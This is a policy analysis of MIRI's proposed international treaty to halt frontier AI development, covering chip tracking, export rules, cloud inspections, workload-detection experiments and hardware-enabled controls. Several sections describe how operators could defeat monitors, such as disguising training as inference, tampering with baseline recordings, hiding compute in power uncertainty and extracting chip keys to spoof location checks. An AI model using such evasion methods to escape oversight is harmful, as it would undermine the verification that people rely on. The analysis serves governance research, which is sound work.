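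This test works for most of today's products, but companies could design around it. Nvidia's gaming cards have matrix circuits but use ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM. In 2025 Nvidia announced a data-center chip for inference, the Rubin CPX, that also lacks HBM. Manufacturers could sell similar chips outside the monitoring system if the annex relied heavily on HBM, but an annex that relied on matrix circuits alone would cover gaming cards and many phones. The definition would probably have to include speed, as the rule on clusters does.

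The drafts also leave it unclear how anyone could buy a small number of new AI chips. Article V does not restrict holdings below the cap, but Article VI requires inspectors to track all new AI chips until they are in declared clusters, so a laboratory that wants one eight-chip H100 server seems to have no way to buy it. Scher and colleagues probably don't intend this, since they discuss monitoring sales of more than one H100-equivalent elsewhere. An exception for small sales would fix the problem, but chipmakers would then need to keep records on many more buyers.

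### Which sales the agreement would allow

No member country could sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, unless the Technical Body authorized and tracked the sale. The Technical Body's starting assumption about whether to authorize a sale would depend on the product and the buyer.

| Product | Buyer in a member country | Buyer outside the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Approval by default | Denial by default |
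| Equipment for making AI chips | Case by case | Denial by default |
| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | No restriction | Needs authorization and tracking |

Chipmaking equipment faces stricter rules than chips because it stays useful for longer. An AI chip is typically useful for a few years, but a factory can go on producing chips for many more. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join the agreement, build up its own chip industry and then leave. They also see access to chips and equipment as a reason for countries to join.

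Under the November agreement, the United States and China would both have to approve each sale of equipment for making AI chips. The United States could therefore block a sale to a Chinese factory, and China could block the delivery of an ASML machine to TSMC's plant in Arizona. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also requires a judgment about whether the buyer might divert the equipment or withdraw from the treaty, but it gives neither country a veto. Chipmakers would probably prefer that version, since they plan new factories years ahead.

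The distinction between the two kinds of equipment may be hard to apply in practice, because the same lithography machine can print processors for phones or for AI. A factory could order one to make phone chips, a sale that would need no approval between members, and later switch to making AI chips. If the Technical Body counted every machine capable of making AI chips, the two vetoes would also apply to much of the equipment used to make chips for phones and laptops.

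Sales to countries outside the agreement would create paperwork for an even larger part of the industry. The book's draft treaty defines an advanced chip as one made on a 28-nanometer or newer process. TSMC was mass-producing 28-nanometer chips in 2011, and many ordinary electronic devices still use them. The treaty would need to specify whether exporting finished phones or cars to a non-member counts as selling the chips inside them. If it does, far more companies than the few that make AI chips would have duties under Article VI.

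### What American export rules already require

Chipmakers already have to answer some of the questions that inspectors would ask. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that runs export controls, added checks for chip factories and for the companies that package and test their chips (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). It tightened these checks in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026.

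A factory or packaging company anywhere in the world now needs a license to transfer certain advanced AI chips unless the Bureau recognizes their designer as "approved" or "authorized". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a designer can qualify as authorized only if its headquarters are in Taiwan or one of a list of favored countries, so an Israeli company without approved status faces immediate disruption. The Bureau also presumes that certain advanced processors are controlled AI chips, and the new rule gives manufacturers fewer ways to show otherwise. MIRI's inspectors might adopt a similar presumption, which would require the manufacturer to prove that a doubtful chip was harmless.

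Sellers now also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions. They need one too if they know the chips are going to a data center that provides more than 12 million units of Total Processing Performance, or about 760 H100-equivalents, to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. To show that they didn't know, sellers must keep records of how the data center checks its customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data center refuses to provide enough information, the seller must resolve the problem before going ahead.

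Chip sellers therefore have to know something about their customers' customers. The Bureau maintains that its ban on supplying chips for Chinese companies has applied to rented computing since 2023. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that this may surprise many companies in the region, because the earlier rule didn't expressly mention renting.

These rules would give MIRI's inspectors a useful start, but the Bureau wants to keep advanced chips from particular buyers, while Article VI would account for every chip. Export rules mostly don't apply when one American company sells to another inside the United States, where an estimated 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up. The largest new burden would therefore fall on domestic sales that American chipmakers can now make without a license.

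MIRI's agreement might be more permissive than present policy on sales to China. In January 2026 the Bureau began to consider licenses for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use, an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the chips faced a 25% tariff as they passed through the country. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 2026, about 2% of its data-center revenue, and then stopped shipping them without publicly explaining why.

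Beijing had its own restrictions, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. An H200 has the same raw speed as an H100, so together these chips have more than half as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Under the November agreement, China would be a founding member, and the Technical Body would normally approve such sales. American politicians who support the current controls might find this harder to accept than the inspections.

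Nvidia has opposed restrictions on its market more than once. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, argued that keeping American companies out of China could help their Chinese competitors. His interim successor, Colette Kress, said that the November rule wouldn't affect revenue because many other customers were waiting for chips. The bank Jefferies disagreed and forecast a loss of $44 billion to $62 billion in data-center revenue the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Even if Kress is right, her reasoning wouldn't apply to a worldwide limit on production, because Nvidia couldn't replace lost sales by selling to other customers.

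### An end to faster chips

The tracking rules would be a modest expense for companies this profitable, but Article VIII could cost them far more. It would restrict research into better ways of making AI-relevant chips and into the design of "more performant or more efficient AI chips". The Technical Body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring, so some improvements might survive. But Scher and colleagues clearly mean to stop the design of better AI chips. A more efficient chip needs less electricity for the same work, which makes a secret data center easier to hide. New ways of making chips could also let someone produce them outside the few factories that inspectors would watch.

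Nvidia's business depends on replacing its products with faster ones. Its newest platform, Vera Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, about 19% of data-center revenue, Tom's Hardware reported. A ban that began now would probably let Nvidia keep making Rubin chips, because their design already exists. It is less clear what would happen to a chip that had been designed but not yet manufactured.

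The drafts also don't specify which existing chip would set the ban's performance limit. A limit set by the best chip in the world would let AMD and Huawei keep improving their products until they matched it, while a limit set by each company's own best chip would preserve Nvidia's lead.

The restriction on manufacturing research would affect other industries more than MIRI's discussion of Article VI suggests. TSMC often uses the same process to make phone processors and AI chips, so a ban on improving that process would also slow progress in phones and laptops, even if inspectors could tell the finished chips apart. The annex could exempt research for other products, but what TSMC learned from it would probably also help it make better AI chips.

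To enforce the ban, Scher and colleagues would rather monitor chip companies than individual engineers. They count about 900,000 employees at the main hardware companies, a figure that includes Samsung's and Huawei's entire workforces, and guess that only a few thousand researchers are crucial. A small group of engineers who left TSMC couldn't build an advanced factory without equipment and materials from many other companies. A small team could more easily design chips, because design can be done on computers, but it would still need a factory to make them.

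### What production would continue

Both drafts would let companies keep making existing AI chips under monitoring. Data centers would need these chips to replace old ones and to run existing models for customers. Nvidia could also keep selling gaming cards and other products, subject to any limits in the annexes. But its revenue outside data centers was only $8.2 billion in the October quarter, 7% of its $115.8 billion total.

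The November agreement's limit on annual production, meant to allow for replacement and modest growth, might shrink the industry. By a rough calculation, replacement would take 6 million H100-equivalents a year if the world has about 30 million and a chip lasts five years. That is about a third of the 18 or 19 million that the industry seems to have added in the year to mid-2026. If chips last only three years, replacement would take 10 million, a little over half.

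Demand might fall further than that. Companies now retire working chips because newer ones do more for the same money and electricity. If Article VIII stopped these improvements, owners would have less reason to replace a chip before it failed. Developers would also no longer need chips to train ever larger models. But customers might use existing models much more, and the council would then have to decide whether that counted as modest growth.

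Some of the losses would reach suppliers first. By October 2026, Nvidia had promised to buy $390 billion worth of supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. It expected $203 billion of this to fall due in its next financial year. Most of the latest increase came from multiyear agreements to buy memory, so SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron may be planning their own production around Nvidia's growth. Article VI doesn't cover contracts like these. Governments would have to decide whether Nvidia must pay for parts it couldn't use or its suppliers must absorb the loss.

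### Taiwan and China

TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips in Taiwan, which most governments don't recognize as a country and which China claims as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear power. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its nuclear plants under a three-way agreement with the United States. Taiwan could similarly promise to follow the AI agreement and open TSMC's factories to inspectors.

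The comparison is helpful, but the nuclear inspectors work for an international agency, while the November agreement depends heavily on American and Chinese officials doing their own checks. Taiwan would have good reason to keep Chinese officials out of its most valuable factories, both for its security and because TSMC has Chinese competitors. Taipei might accept inspectors from other countries, but Beijing would then have to trust their reports about most of the world's new AI chips.

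A special arrangement would also have to change how the sales rules treat Taiwan. If Taiwan counted as outside the agreement, the rules would by default deny ASML's sales to TSMC and sales of finished AI chips to Taiwanese companies, including those that assemble them into servers. Read literally, the agreement could therefore cut off the supply chain it was supposed to monitor.

The supply chain is less narrow than MIRI's figures imply because China has its own chip industry, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge produces some notable AI chips. Huawei relies mainly on Chinese factories, so American officials could learn little about Huawei's current output from the records of TSMC and its suppliers. They would need access to the Chinese factories, or at least reliable counts of their wafers and working chips. Beijing might regard those counts as secrets, since they would show how well its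 industry was coping with American export controls.

Under the agreement, China would also have to give up, or at least slow, its attempt to catch up in chipmaking. The United States could veto new equipment for Chinese AI chip factories, and Article VIII could stop Chinese engineers from developing better manufacturing methods. In return, Chinese companies could normally buy American AI chips, but Beijing has been restricting H200 imports, partly to encourage the use of Chinese processors. China might want a later freeze date, or permission to develop its factories up to TSMC's present level. Either concession would make China less dependent on foreign suppliers, so other countries would have less time to react if it withdrew from the agreement.

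## What cloud providers would have to do

Article VI would require tracking each new chip only until it reached a declared facility, where Article VII would apply. Cloud companies would then have to do much of the work, because the American hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing power and rent out a large part of it. They already record how much computing each customer uses in order to bill for it. They would also have to convince inspectors, some from a rival country, that none of that computing went into prohibited training.

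### Turning a data center into a monitored facility

Article VII is nearly the same in both draft treaties. Each country would accept continuous on-site checks of how chips are used in its declared clusters. The article lists possible methods and leaves the choice to the body that runs the agreement.

Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need to be on site, since remote monitoring isn't yet secure. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five people, so a site with one American and one Chinese inspector always present would need ten. Tamper-proof cameras could cover the rest of the building and might show, for example, a technician adding a cable between two racks or wheeling out a server.

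Inspectors would also measure power, heat and network traffic, using instruments outside the chips that the operator couldn't alter through software. The operator would declare what each group of chips was doing. If it reported a hall as idle while the hall drew enough power for thousands of busy chips, inspectors would have reason to investigate.

A meter can't prove that a declared job was the real one, so inspectors would rerun some of the declared work. For a training job, they could start from a saved copy of the weights, repeat a short stretch with the same code and data, and check whether the result matched the next saved copy, allowing for small rounding differences. If an operator had falsified 5% of the stretches, inspectors who reran 60 randomly chosen stretches would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified stretch.

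The agreement's technical staff could also restrict how the chips run by slowing the links between them, capping their speed or memory bandwidth, or limiting the number formats they use. Limiting formats could let supercomputers continue scientific work while making them less useful for AI. Physics and weather models often need 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. An H100 does 64-bit arithmetic at about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed, so a machine restricted to 64 bits would be poor at AI, provided that inspectors could make sure nobody lifted the restriction.

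If none of these methods gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep confirming that they stayed off. This is the easiest condition to check, but it could be the most expensive part of Article VII for a cloud company. An owner who had broken no rule might have to shut down a data center because the inspectors' methods weren't good enough, and Article VII doesn't mention compensation.

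### One rented job, from order to confirmation

Suppose a legal software company rents 64 H100s for ten days to adapt an existing model to its clients' contracts. At half the chips' peak speed, the job takes about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP. That is above the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 but below the 10^23 limit on post-training, so the company may run the job with approval.

Today the company could probably start within minutes of ordering. Under the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it would first have to give its government all its training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and the government would pass these to the international agency. The wait might be 30 days or longer, three times the length of the job. Agency staff would get supervised access to the contracts, with a log of who looked at what and protection against copying. The agency could refuse the job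 if it didn't see enough of the data. It could also approve small changes in advance, so that the company's engineers wouldn't have to ask each time they adjusted a setting.

Once the company had approval, the cloud provider would assign it eight servers and tell the inspectors which ones. Meters would record the servers' power and traffic during the run. The agency could ask for saved copies of the model at any point, including the finished one, and could order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

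Afterward the inspectors would compare the declaration with the records. Sixty-four H100s can do at most 5.5 × 10^22 operations in ten days in 16-bit arithmetic, so a reliable record of which servers ran, and for how long, would almost be enough to show whether the company had stayed under the post-training limit. Some doubt would remain because the chips work twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, and the book's draft counts the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. The inspectors would then rerun a few stretches of the job and, if the results matched, record it as confirmed.

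Jobs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval, but providers would presumably still have to declare them. Otherwise a customer could split one large run into many small ones, each starting from the weights the previous one produced.

### Why slow connections allow inference but hamper training

Limits on bandwidth are attractive because they would prevent some training instead of only detecting it. A model with 70 billion weights is small enough to fit in one eight-chip server, but servers that train it together have to share their corrections to the weights after every step. At two bytes per weight, each set of corrections is 140 gigabytes. Sending it one way takes about 45 seconds at 25 gigabits per second, the speed that the drafts use to define a cluster. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models large runs in which a whole training step takes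 about a second, so chips on such a slow connection would spend nearly all their time waiting.

When the same server answers a customer's question, it receives some text and sends some back. A thousand-word answer is a few kilobytes and doesn't have to be sent to the other servers. Scher and colleagues therefore say that, with 2025 algorithms, low-bandwidth cables would effectively restrict chips to inference.

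The largest models make this harder, because a single copy can occupy several servers and then needs fast links between them even for inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), an earlier MIRI report, notes that training and inference also both benefit from fast links inside a server, so the traffic there may not show which one is going on. The report also considers a network that carries data only from the chips holding a model's early layers to those holding its later ones. This would obstruct training, which has to send corrections backward. But it would probably require custom equipment, and Scher and Thiergart don't know how easily an operator could get around it.

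Looking for jobs that use thousands of chips is a less promising test. Scher and Thiergart rate its feasibility as low for an international agreement, because a government that controls a data center can split a large job into harmless-looking pieces.

Developers could also learn to train over slow connections, for instance by sharing model updates less often. Both drafts would restrict research into these methods. The bandwidth test therefore depends partly on research restrictions that inspectors would have to enforce elsewhere.

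Reinforcement learning weakens the test even without new research. In this training, a model attempts the same problems many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is ordinary inference and can take much of the computing. A developer could produce them on thousands of poorly connected servers, then send the text to a small, fast cluster that adjusts the weights. The servers would periodically need the new weights, but a 45-second transfer every ten minutes matters little.

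The book's draft explicitly counts reinforcement learning as training, so the law would be clear enough on this point. Inspectors could check that the weights on an inference server never changed, or limit large transfers into it. But a useful server has to send its answers out, and whoever receives them can use them to train a model elsewhere.

### How well instruments can recognize training

Most of the experiments on this question date from 2026. Their results are encouraging for single chips, less so for whole data centers.

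In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman, who works at MIRI, and Tajdari taught a program to recognize training from readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They took these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of GPU. The program classified 98.2% of the work correctly and wrongly flagged about 3% of the permitted work. At that rate, if 100,000 chips each ran a separate permitted job, about 3,000 jobs would be wrongly flagged.

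They also spent five rounds trying to evade the program with 20 families of disguise. Accuracy against methods that were new to the program averaged 92%, but it fell to 43% against the most effective one. That method mixed brief training updates into long stretches of inference and used low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added weights. Reinforcement learning alternates between inference and updates in a similar way, so this weakness may matter more than one would expect from the average.

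The readings also come from the chip itself, so an operator who controls its software could falsify them. A cloud company could use the method on its customers now, but foreign inspectors couldn't rely on it to check the cloud company unless the hardware had built-in protection against tampering.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. Their program caught 48% to 88% of cases of the same kind of mixed, low-rank training, depending on the model. The rate rose to at least 98% when they added a rule to detect the short, deep dip in power that occurs when the weights change. The four ways of disguising training that they tried cut its speed by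 28% to 69%. They conclude that the method needs physical access and probably a continuous presence at the site, which fits MIRI's plan for resident inspectors.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a different approach, which needs no examples of cheating. He recorded the current while a chip did its declared work, then looked for current that didn't match the recording. The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. This is an excellent result, but it comes from one chip running one very small model. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The chip was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours, so the rate for busy chips is very uncertain. Even a correct alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared.

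Kimpson found a more serious weakness in the baseline recordings. The method sets its alarm threshold from about 28 minutes of recorded declared work. When he added 90 seconds of training to those recordings, the method stopped detecting one kind of hidden training, and there was no other sign of a problem. He therefore advises inspectors to witness the recordings, make them on several days, and regularly test the monitor with training that closely resembles the permitted work. A cloud provider that serves hundreds of models would need recordings of every kind of work it declares, and he did not test how that burden would grow.

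Putting one meter on the whole building would be much simpler. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then exchange corrections together, so the building's power rises and falls about once a second. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise, which varied the work in each step, hid the run in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise also roughly doubled or tripled the computing needed for the same result, and in the worst case increased it even more. In the simulations, however, the main run accounted for 90% of the AI computers' peak power. A run that took up a tenth of a busy data center would presumably leave a much fainter trace, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real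 data center.

Total energy use turns out to be weak evidence. The same three researchers, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), worked out how much hidden computing a power reading could conceal. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's clock speed. An operator can therefore run the declared work cheaply, let the inspectors assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on something else:

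hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per declared operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Based on measurements on Nvidia A100s, the upper limit on hidden work was 116% of the chips' declared capacity. It can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format. The researchers also found a way to hide at least 41% in practice. The limit fell to 5.9% when inspectors could rerun the declared work and the tightest of several further restrictions applied.

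Even that would be too much for MIRI's purposes. If the same percentage applied to a data center with 100,000 H100s, the hidden part could reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about two days. Besides adding up the energy, inspectors would need to recognize the pattern of training or prevent it with slow connections. Scher and colleagues call verification research nascent and would have the international body develop better methods. Until it did, the power-off rule might apply to a lot of hardware.

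### What cloud providers can see today

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a much milder role for these companies. Providers would secure their data centers, record how much computing each customer used, verify customers' identities and some facts about their work, and cut off customers who broke the law. Banks already do something similar to prevent money laundering. The proposal concentrated on the few customers with very large jobs.

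Providers have much of the necessary information. They know from billing who is paying and for how many chips, and they collect basic technical data about the hardware. Heim and colleagues concluded that this information was probably enough to tell whether a job was large-scale training and how much computing it had used. Without access to a customer's code and data, providers can't normally tell what data the customer trained on or whether the customer tested the model for dangerous abilities.

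American policy briefly moved in this direction. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. It also called for cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed detailed identification rules in January 2024. President Trump rescinded the order a year later, which ended the reporting requirement for developers. That didn't by itself withdraw the proposed identification rules, because they also relied on an older order about foreign hackers.

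The November 2026 export rule revived part of the idea by making some chip sellers keep records of how data centers check their customers. But the rule targets Chinese companies, so an American startup training a model in Texas would have nothing to report.

The technical side of the proposal has advanced further than the legal side. Rahman and Tajdari, thinking partly of cloud customers, tested the kind of classifier that Heim and colleagues had thought possible. A customer might divide a training run among several providers so that none of them noticed its size. To detect this, each provider would have to recognize training on its own machines, and someone would have to combine the providers' reports. The inspectors MIRI proposes would be well placed to do so because they would be at every large provider.

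But Heim and colleagues designed their scheme for a government that largely trusts the provider to check its customers. Article VII of MIRI's proposal treats both the provider and its government as possible violators. Google, for instance, trains its own models on its own chips, so there is no outside customer whose bill could reveal the work.

MIRI's scheme might eventually have to include monitoring what customers ask models to do. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors could mostly leave inference alone, because as of August 2025 models didn't obviously seem capable enough to speed up work on superintelligence. Models have improved a great deal since then. AI companies already look for some dangerous requests, such as those for help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues doubt that this monitoring is comprehensive. If running a model could advance prohibited research, power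 meters would help little, and somebody would have to read the requests.

### Other people's chips

Cloud companies would also host the clusters that have to leave universities and smaller firms. Some data-center businesses already rent space to customers who bring their own servers. The hyperscalers mostly build their data centers around their own designs for racks, power and cooling, so a university's machines might not fit without changes. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a provider that took in 1,000 of them could need about 10 megawatts, plus cooling, at a time when power is scarce.

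The host would be responsible for hardware it didn't own. Article V doesn't set a price for the service or specify who pays if a server breaks. Owners would have little bargaining power, because they couldn't lawfully take their machines back. Governments might therefore have to regulate the fees or run some of the facilities themselves.

### Customers' secrets and foreign inspectors

The legal software company in the example would have to show outsiders its code and its clients' contracts. Many customers would object to this more than to the delay. Both drafts include promises to limit what inspectors learn, and Scher and colleagues say verification methods should give inspectors only the information they need. Trade secrets would be hardest to protect under the November agreement, because the Technical Body would tell the American and Chinese governments what it learned about declared runs.

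Rerunning work creates the most direct conflict with customer privacy. To repeat a sample of inference, inspectors need the questions people asked, which may include medical records or private letters. European data-protection law already restricts how cloud companies handle such material. The problem might be smaller if the sample were rerun on a sealed machine inside the same data center and inspectors saw only whether the results matched, but both sides would have to trust that machine.

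Power meters don't read anyone's files, but they still pose a security risk. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out a model's structure and even its weights. A foreign inspector might therefore use a sensitive probe to help steal the model it was meant to monitor. Slower instruments would probably reveal less, and they may be good enough for monitoring. Gargiulo and Kulp lost little accuracy when they cut their sampling rate by a factor of 256, and the meter for a whole building needs only two readings a second.

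Military and intelligence work is harder still. Amazon and Microsoft run separate data centers for American agencies, and some of these would exceed the cap of 16 H100-equivalents. Article VII allows different methods for sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues say this might mean more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners, and they acknowledge that other countries might consider it unfair. The exception also weakens the checks where a government would have the best opportunity to cheat, since it could hide a training project by calling the site military.

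Foreign customers, even those from countries outside the agreement, could still rent chips because inspectors would already be monitoring them. Scher and colleagues mention that members could withdraw this access if they needed to put more pressure on a country to join. A European ministry might stop using an American cloud if it learned that Chinese inspectors worked in its data centers. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that even their lighter scheme could make it harder for American providers to sell to foreign governments. They also thought it would succeed only if many countries adopted it, because customers could otherwise move to a country with weaker oversight. A worldwide agreement would leave customers with fewer such countries to move to.

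### What the new data centers would be for

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of that is for warehouses and ordinary computing, but much of it is for AI. A ban on frontier training would remove one of the main reasons for building the largest clusters.

MIRI's proposal wouldn't make most existing chips useless. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used less than a fifth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and some of that was inference. The buildings and power connections would also keep their value for other work. The expensive high-speed networks would lose more of their value, particularly if inspectors replaced them with slow ones. Demand for inference to fill the remaining capacity would depend on how many more uses people found for models that no longer improved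 much. Investors have been paying for better models as well as more copies of the current ones, so they would probably expect much lower returns.

### Inspectors at nuclear plants and slaughterhouses

MIRI responds to the complaint that these measures are too intrusive by noting that governments already take similar ones elsewhere. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant in the United States. American meat companies may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors around the world, and over 23,000 of its seals protect nuclear material and equipment. Under START I, which took effect in 1994, the United States and Russia gave each other the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights,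 along with any equipment needed to play it back.

The meat rule is the closest precedent for the power-off rule, because a slaughterhouse has to stop work if nobody can inspect it. It shows that a large private industry can operate under such a condition. But the inspectors at slaughterhouses and American nuclear plants work for the companies' own government, and they have no rival industry at home that would profit from what they saw. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a better precedent for foreign inspectors, but its cameras and seals mostly protect material that stays in one place, whereas a data center can change its work in seconds.

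Scher and colleagues also present monitoring as a milder alternative to getting rid of the chips, since it lets companies keep selling inference. A cloud provider that agreed governments had to do one or the other would have good reason to let the inspectors in, but a provider that thought the danger remote would mainly see delays, lost customers and a risk to its secrets.

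## The view that controls should be built into the chips

MIRI's plan needs so many inspectors because governments can't yet rely on reports from the chips. Some researchers would rather make those reports reliable than gather the chips. They propose hardware-enabled mechanisms, features in a chip or attached to it that report or limit where the chip runs and what it does.

If controls built into the chips could verify where a university lab's 24 H100s were and that nobody had used them for prohibited training, the lab could keep them instead of sending them to a monitored facility. Those facilities would not need space, power and cooling for thousands of small clusters, and foreign inspectors would have less reason to enter data centers or read customers' files.

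*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues for building controls into chips. It argues that broad export controls alienate AI companies and friendly countries, encourage buyers to look for chips made elsewhere, and are hard to enforce against smugglers. With secure hardware, a government could apply narrower rules to each chip and change them with a software update. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adds that useful and dangerous models are trained on the same hardware, so governments that can't tell the two apart may end up restricting both.

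### Location checks and signed reports

A location check relies on the limited speed of signals. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. If an owner claimed that a chip was in Kuala Lumpur when it was in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away, a server in Kuala Lumpur would have to wait at least 25 milliseconds for the reply. The owner could add delay to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it seem closer.

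The weak point of location checks is how a chip proves its identity. Each chip signs its replies with a secret private key stored inside it. An owner who extracted the key could install it in a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would answer the checks while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Researchers have demonstrated location checks on H100s, but a demonstration with a cooperative owner is weak evidence that the method would withstand this attack.

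A chip can also use the same key to sign reports about its work. Its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, would count operations or sample the contents of memory and sign the result. Anyone with the matching public key could confirm that the report came from that chip and that nobody had altered it. The chipmaker would have to sign the firmware too, because an owner could otherwise install a version that produced false reports.

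### Licenses, limited links and sealed enclosures

Unlike a signed report, an expiring license could stop a violation, because the chip would stop working without a new one. Before the license ran out, the chip would generate a random number, which the owner would send to a regulator to include in a new signed license. The number would prevent the owner from reusing an old license or copying one to another chip. Researchers call this offline licensing because it would work even in a data center with no internet connection, since somebody could carry the messages on a memory stick.

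*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a version that chipmakers could deliver as a firmware update. It estimates that existing chips could support licensing within a year if they have certain fairly common security features. A follow-up, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), says that a sophisticated attacker might defeat the update by physically attacking a single point in the chip. The newer design would put thousands of small security blocks into future chips, each checking the license separately, so an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them without ruining the chip.

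*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 RAND working paper by Kulp and colleagues, considered offline licensing and "fixed sets" as possible conditions for exempting chips from export controls. A fixed set is a small group of chips that can exchange data at full speed with each other but only slowly with chips outside the group. A buyer could run models or do modest training but would find it hard to combine thousands of chips for a frontier training run. If each set were limited to 16 H100s, the hardware would help enforce MIRI's cap.

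*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara et al., 2025) notes that such features could also confirm how a cluster is connected and help protect model weights from theft. But reinforcement learning could get around limits on links under this approach, as it could under MIRI's.

All of these mechanisms depend on keeping the owner from opening and altering the hardware. Shavit acknowledges that someone with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's firmware protections and signatures. But most such attacks damage the chip, so he suggests packaging that would make the damage obvious to an inspector.

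A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would go further. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody be able to bypass the checks without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose putting a second processor beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure to check the chip's work against the current rules. But a faulty sensor or a careless repair could destroy an expensive chip whose owner had done nothing wrong.

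Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see the design's greatest advantages in international governance. The second processor could give another government verifiable evidence of what the chip had done and would be able to do. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the paper, the last in a series of three.

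### Shavit's logged training and sampled inspections

Shavit's scheme combines signed records with occasional inspections to detect large training runs, even when a government is trying to hide them. The firmware briefly pauses a chip at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory. It then computes a hash, a short string that identifies those weights, and stores it where the owner can't change it. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights beforehand.

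The owner keeps the copied weights and a transcript of the training run, which includes the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Later, inspectors choose some chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. For every hash, the owner must provide a transcript that would have produced the hashed weights, and the two sides check it together by a method that keeps the data and the model confidential. Shavit considers it plausible that a convincing false transcript would be very hard to make, but he treats the checking method as an unsolved research problem. The owner could send the chosen chips to a neutral site for inspection, which would keep inspectors out of the data center.

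Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a prohibited run. For a run that lasts one inspection period, Shavit's formula comes down to two steps:

chance that one inspected chip reveals the run = share of all chips used in the run × chance that a participating chip saved its weights

inspections needed = ln(1 − desired chance of detection) ÷ ln(1 − chance that one inspected chip reveals the run)

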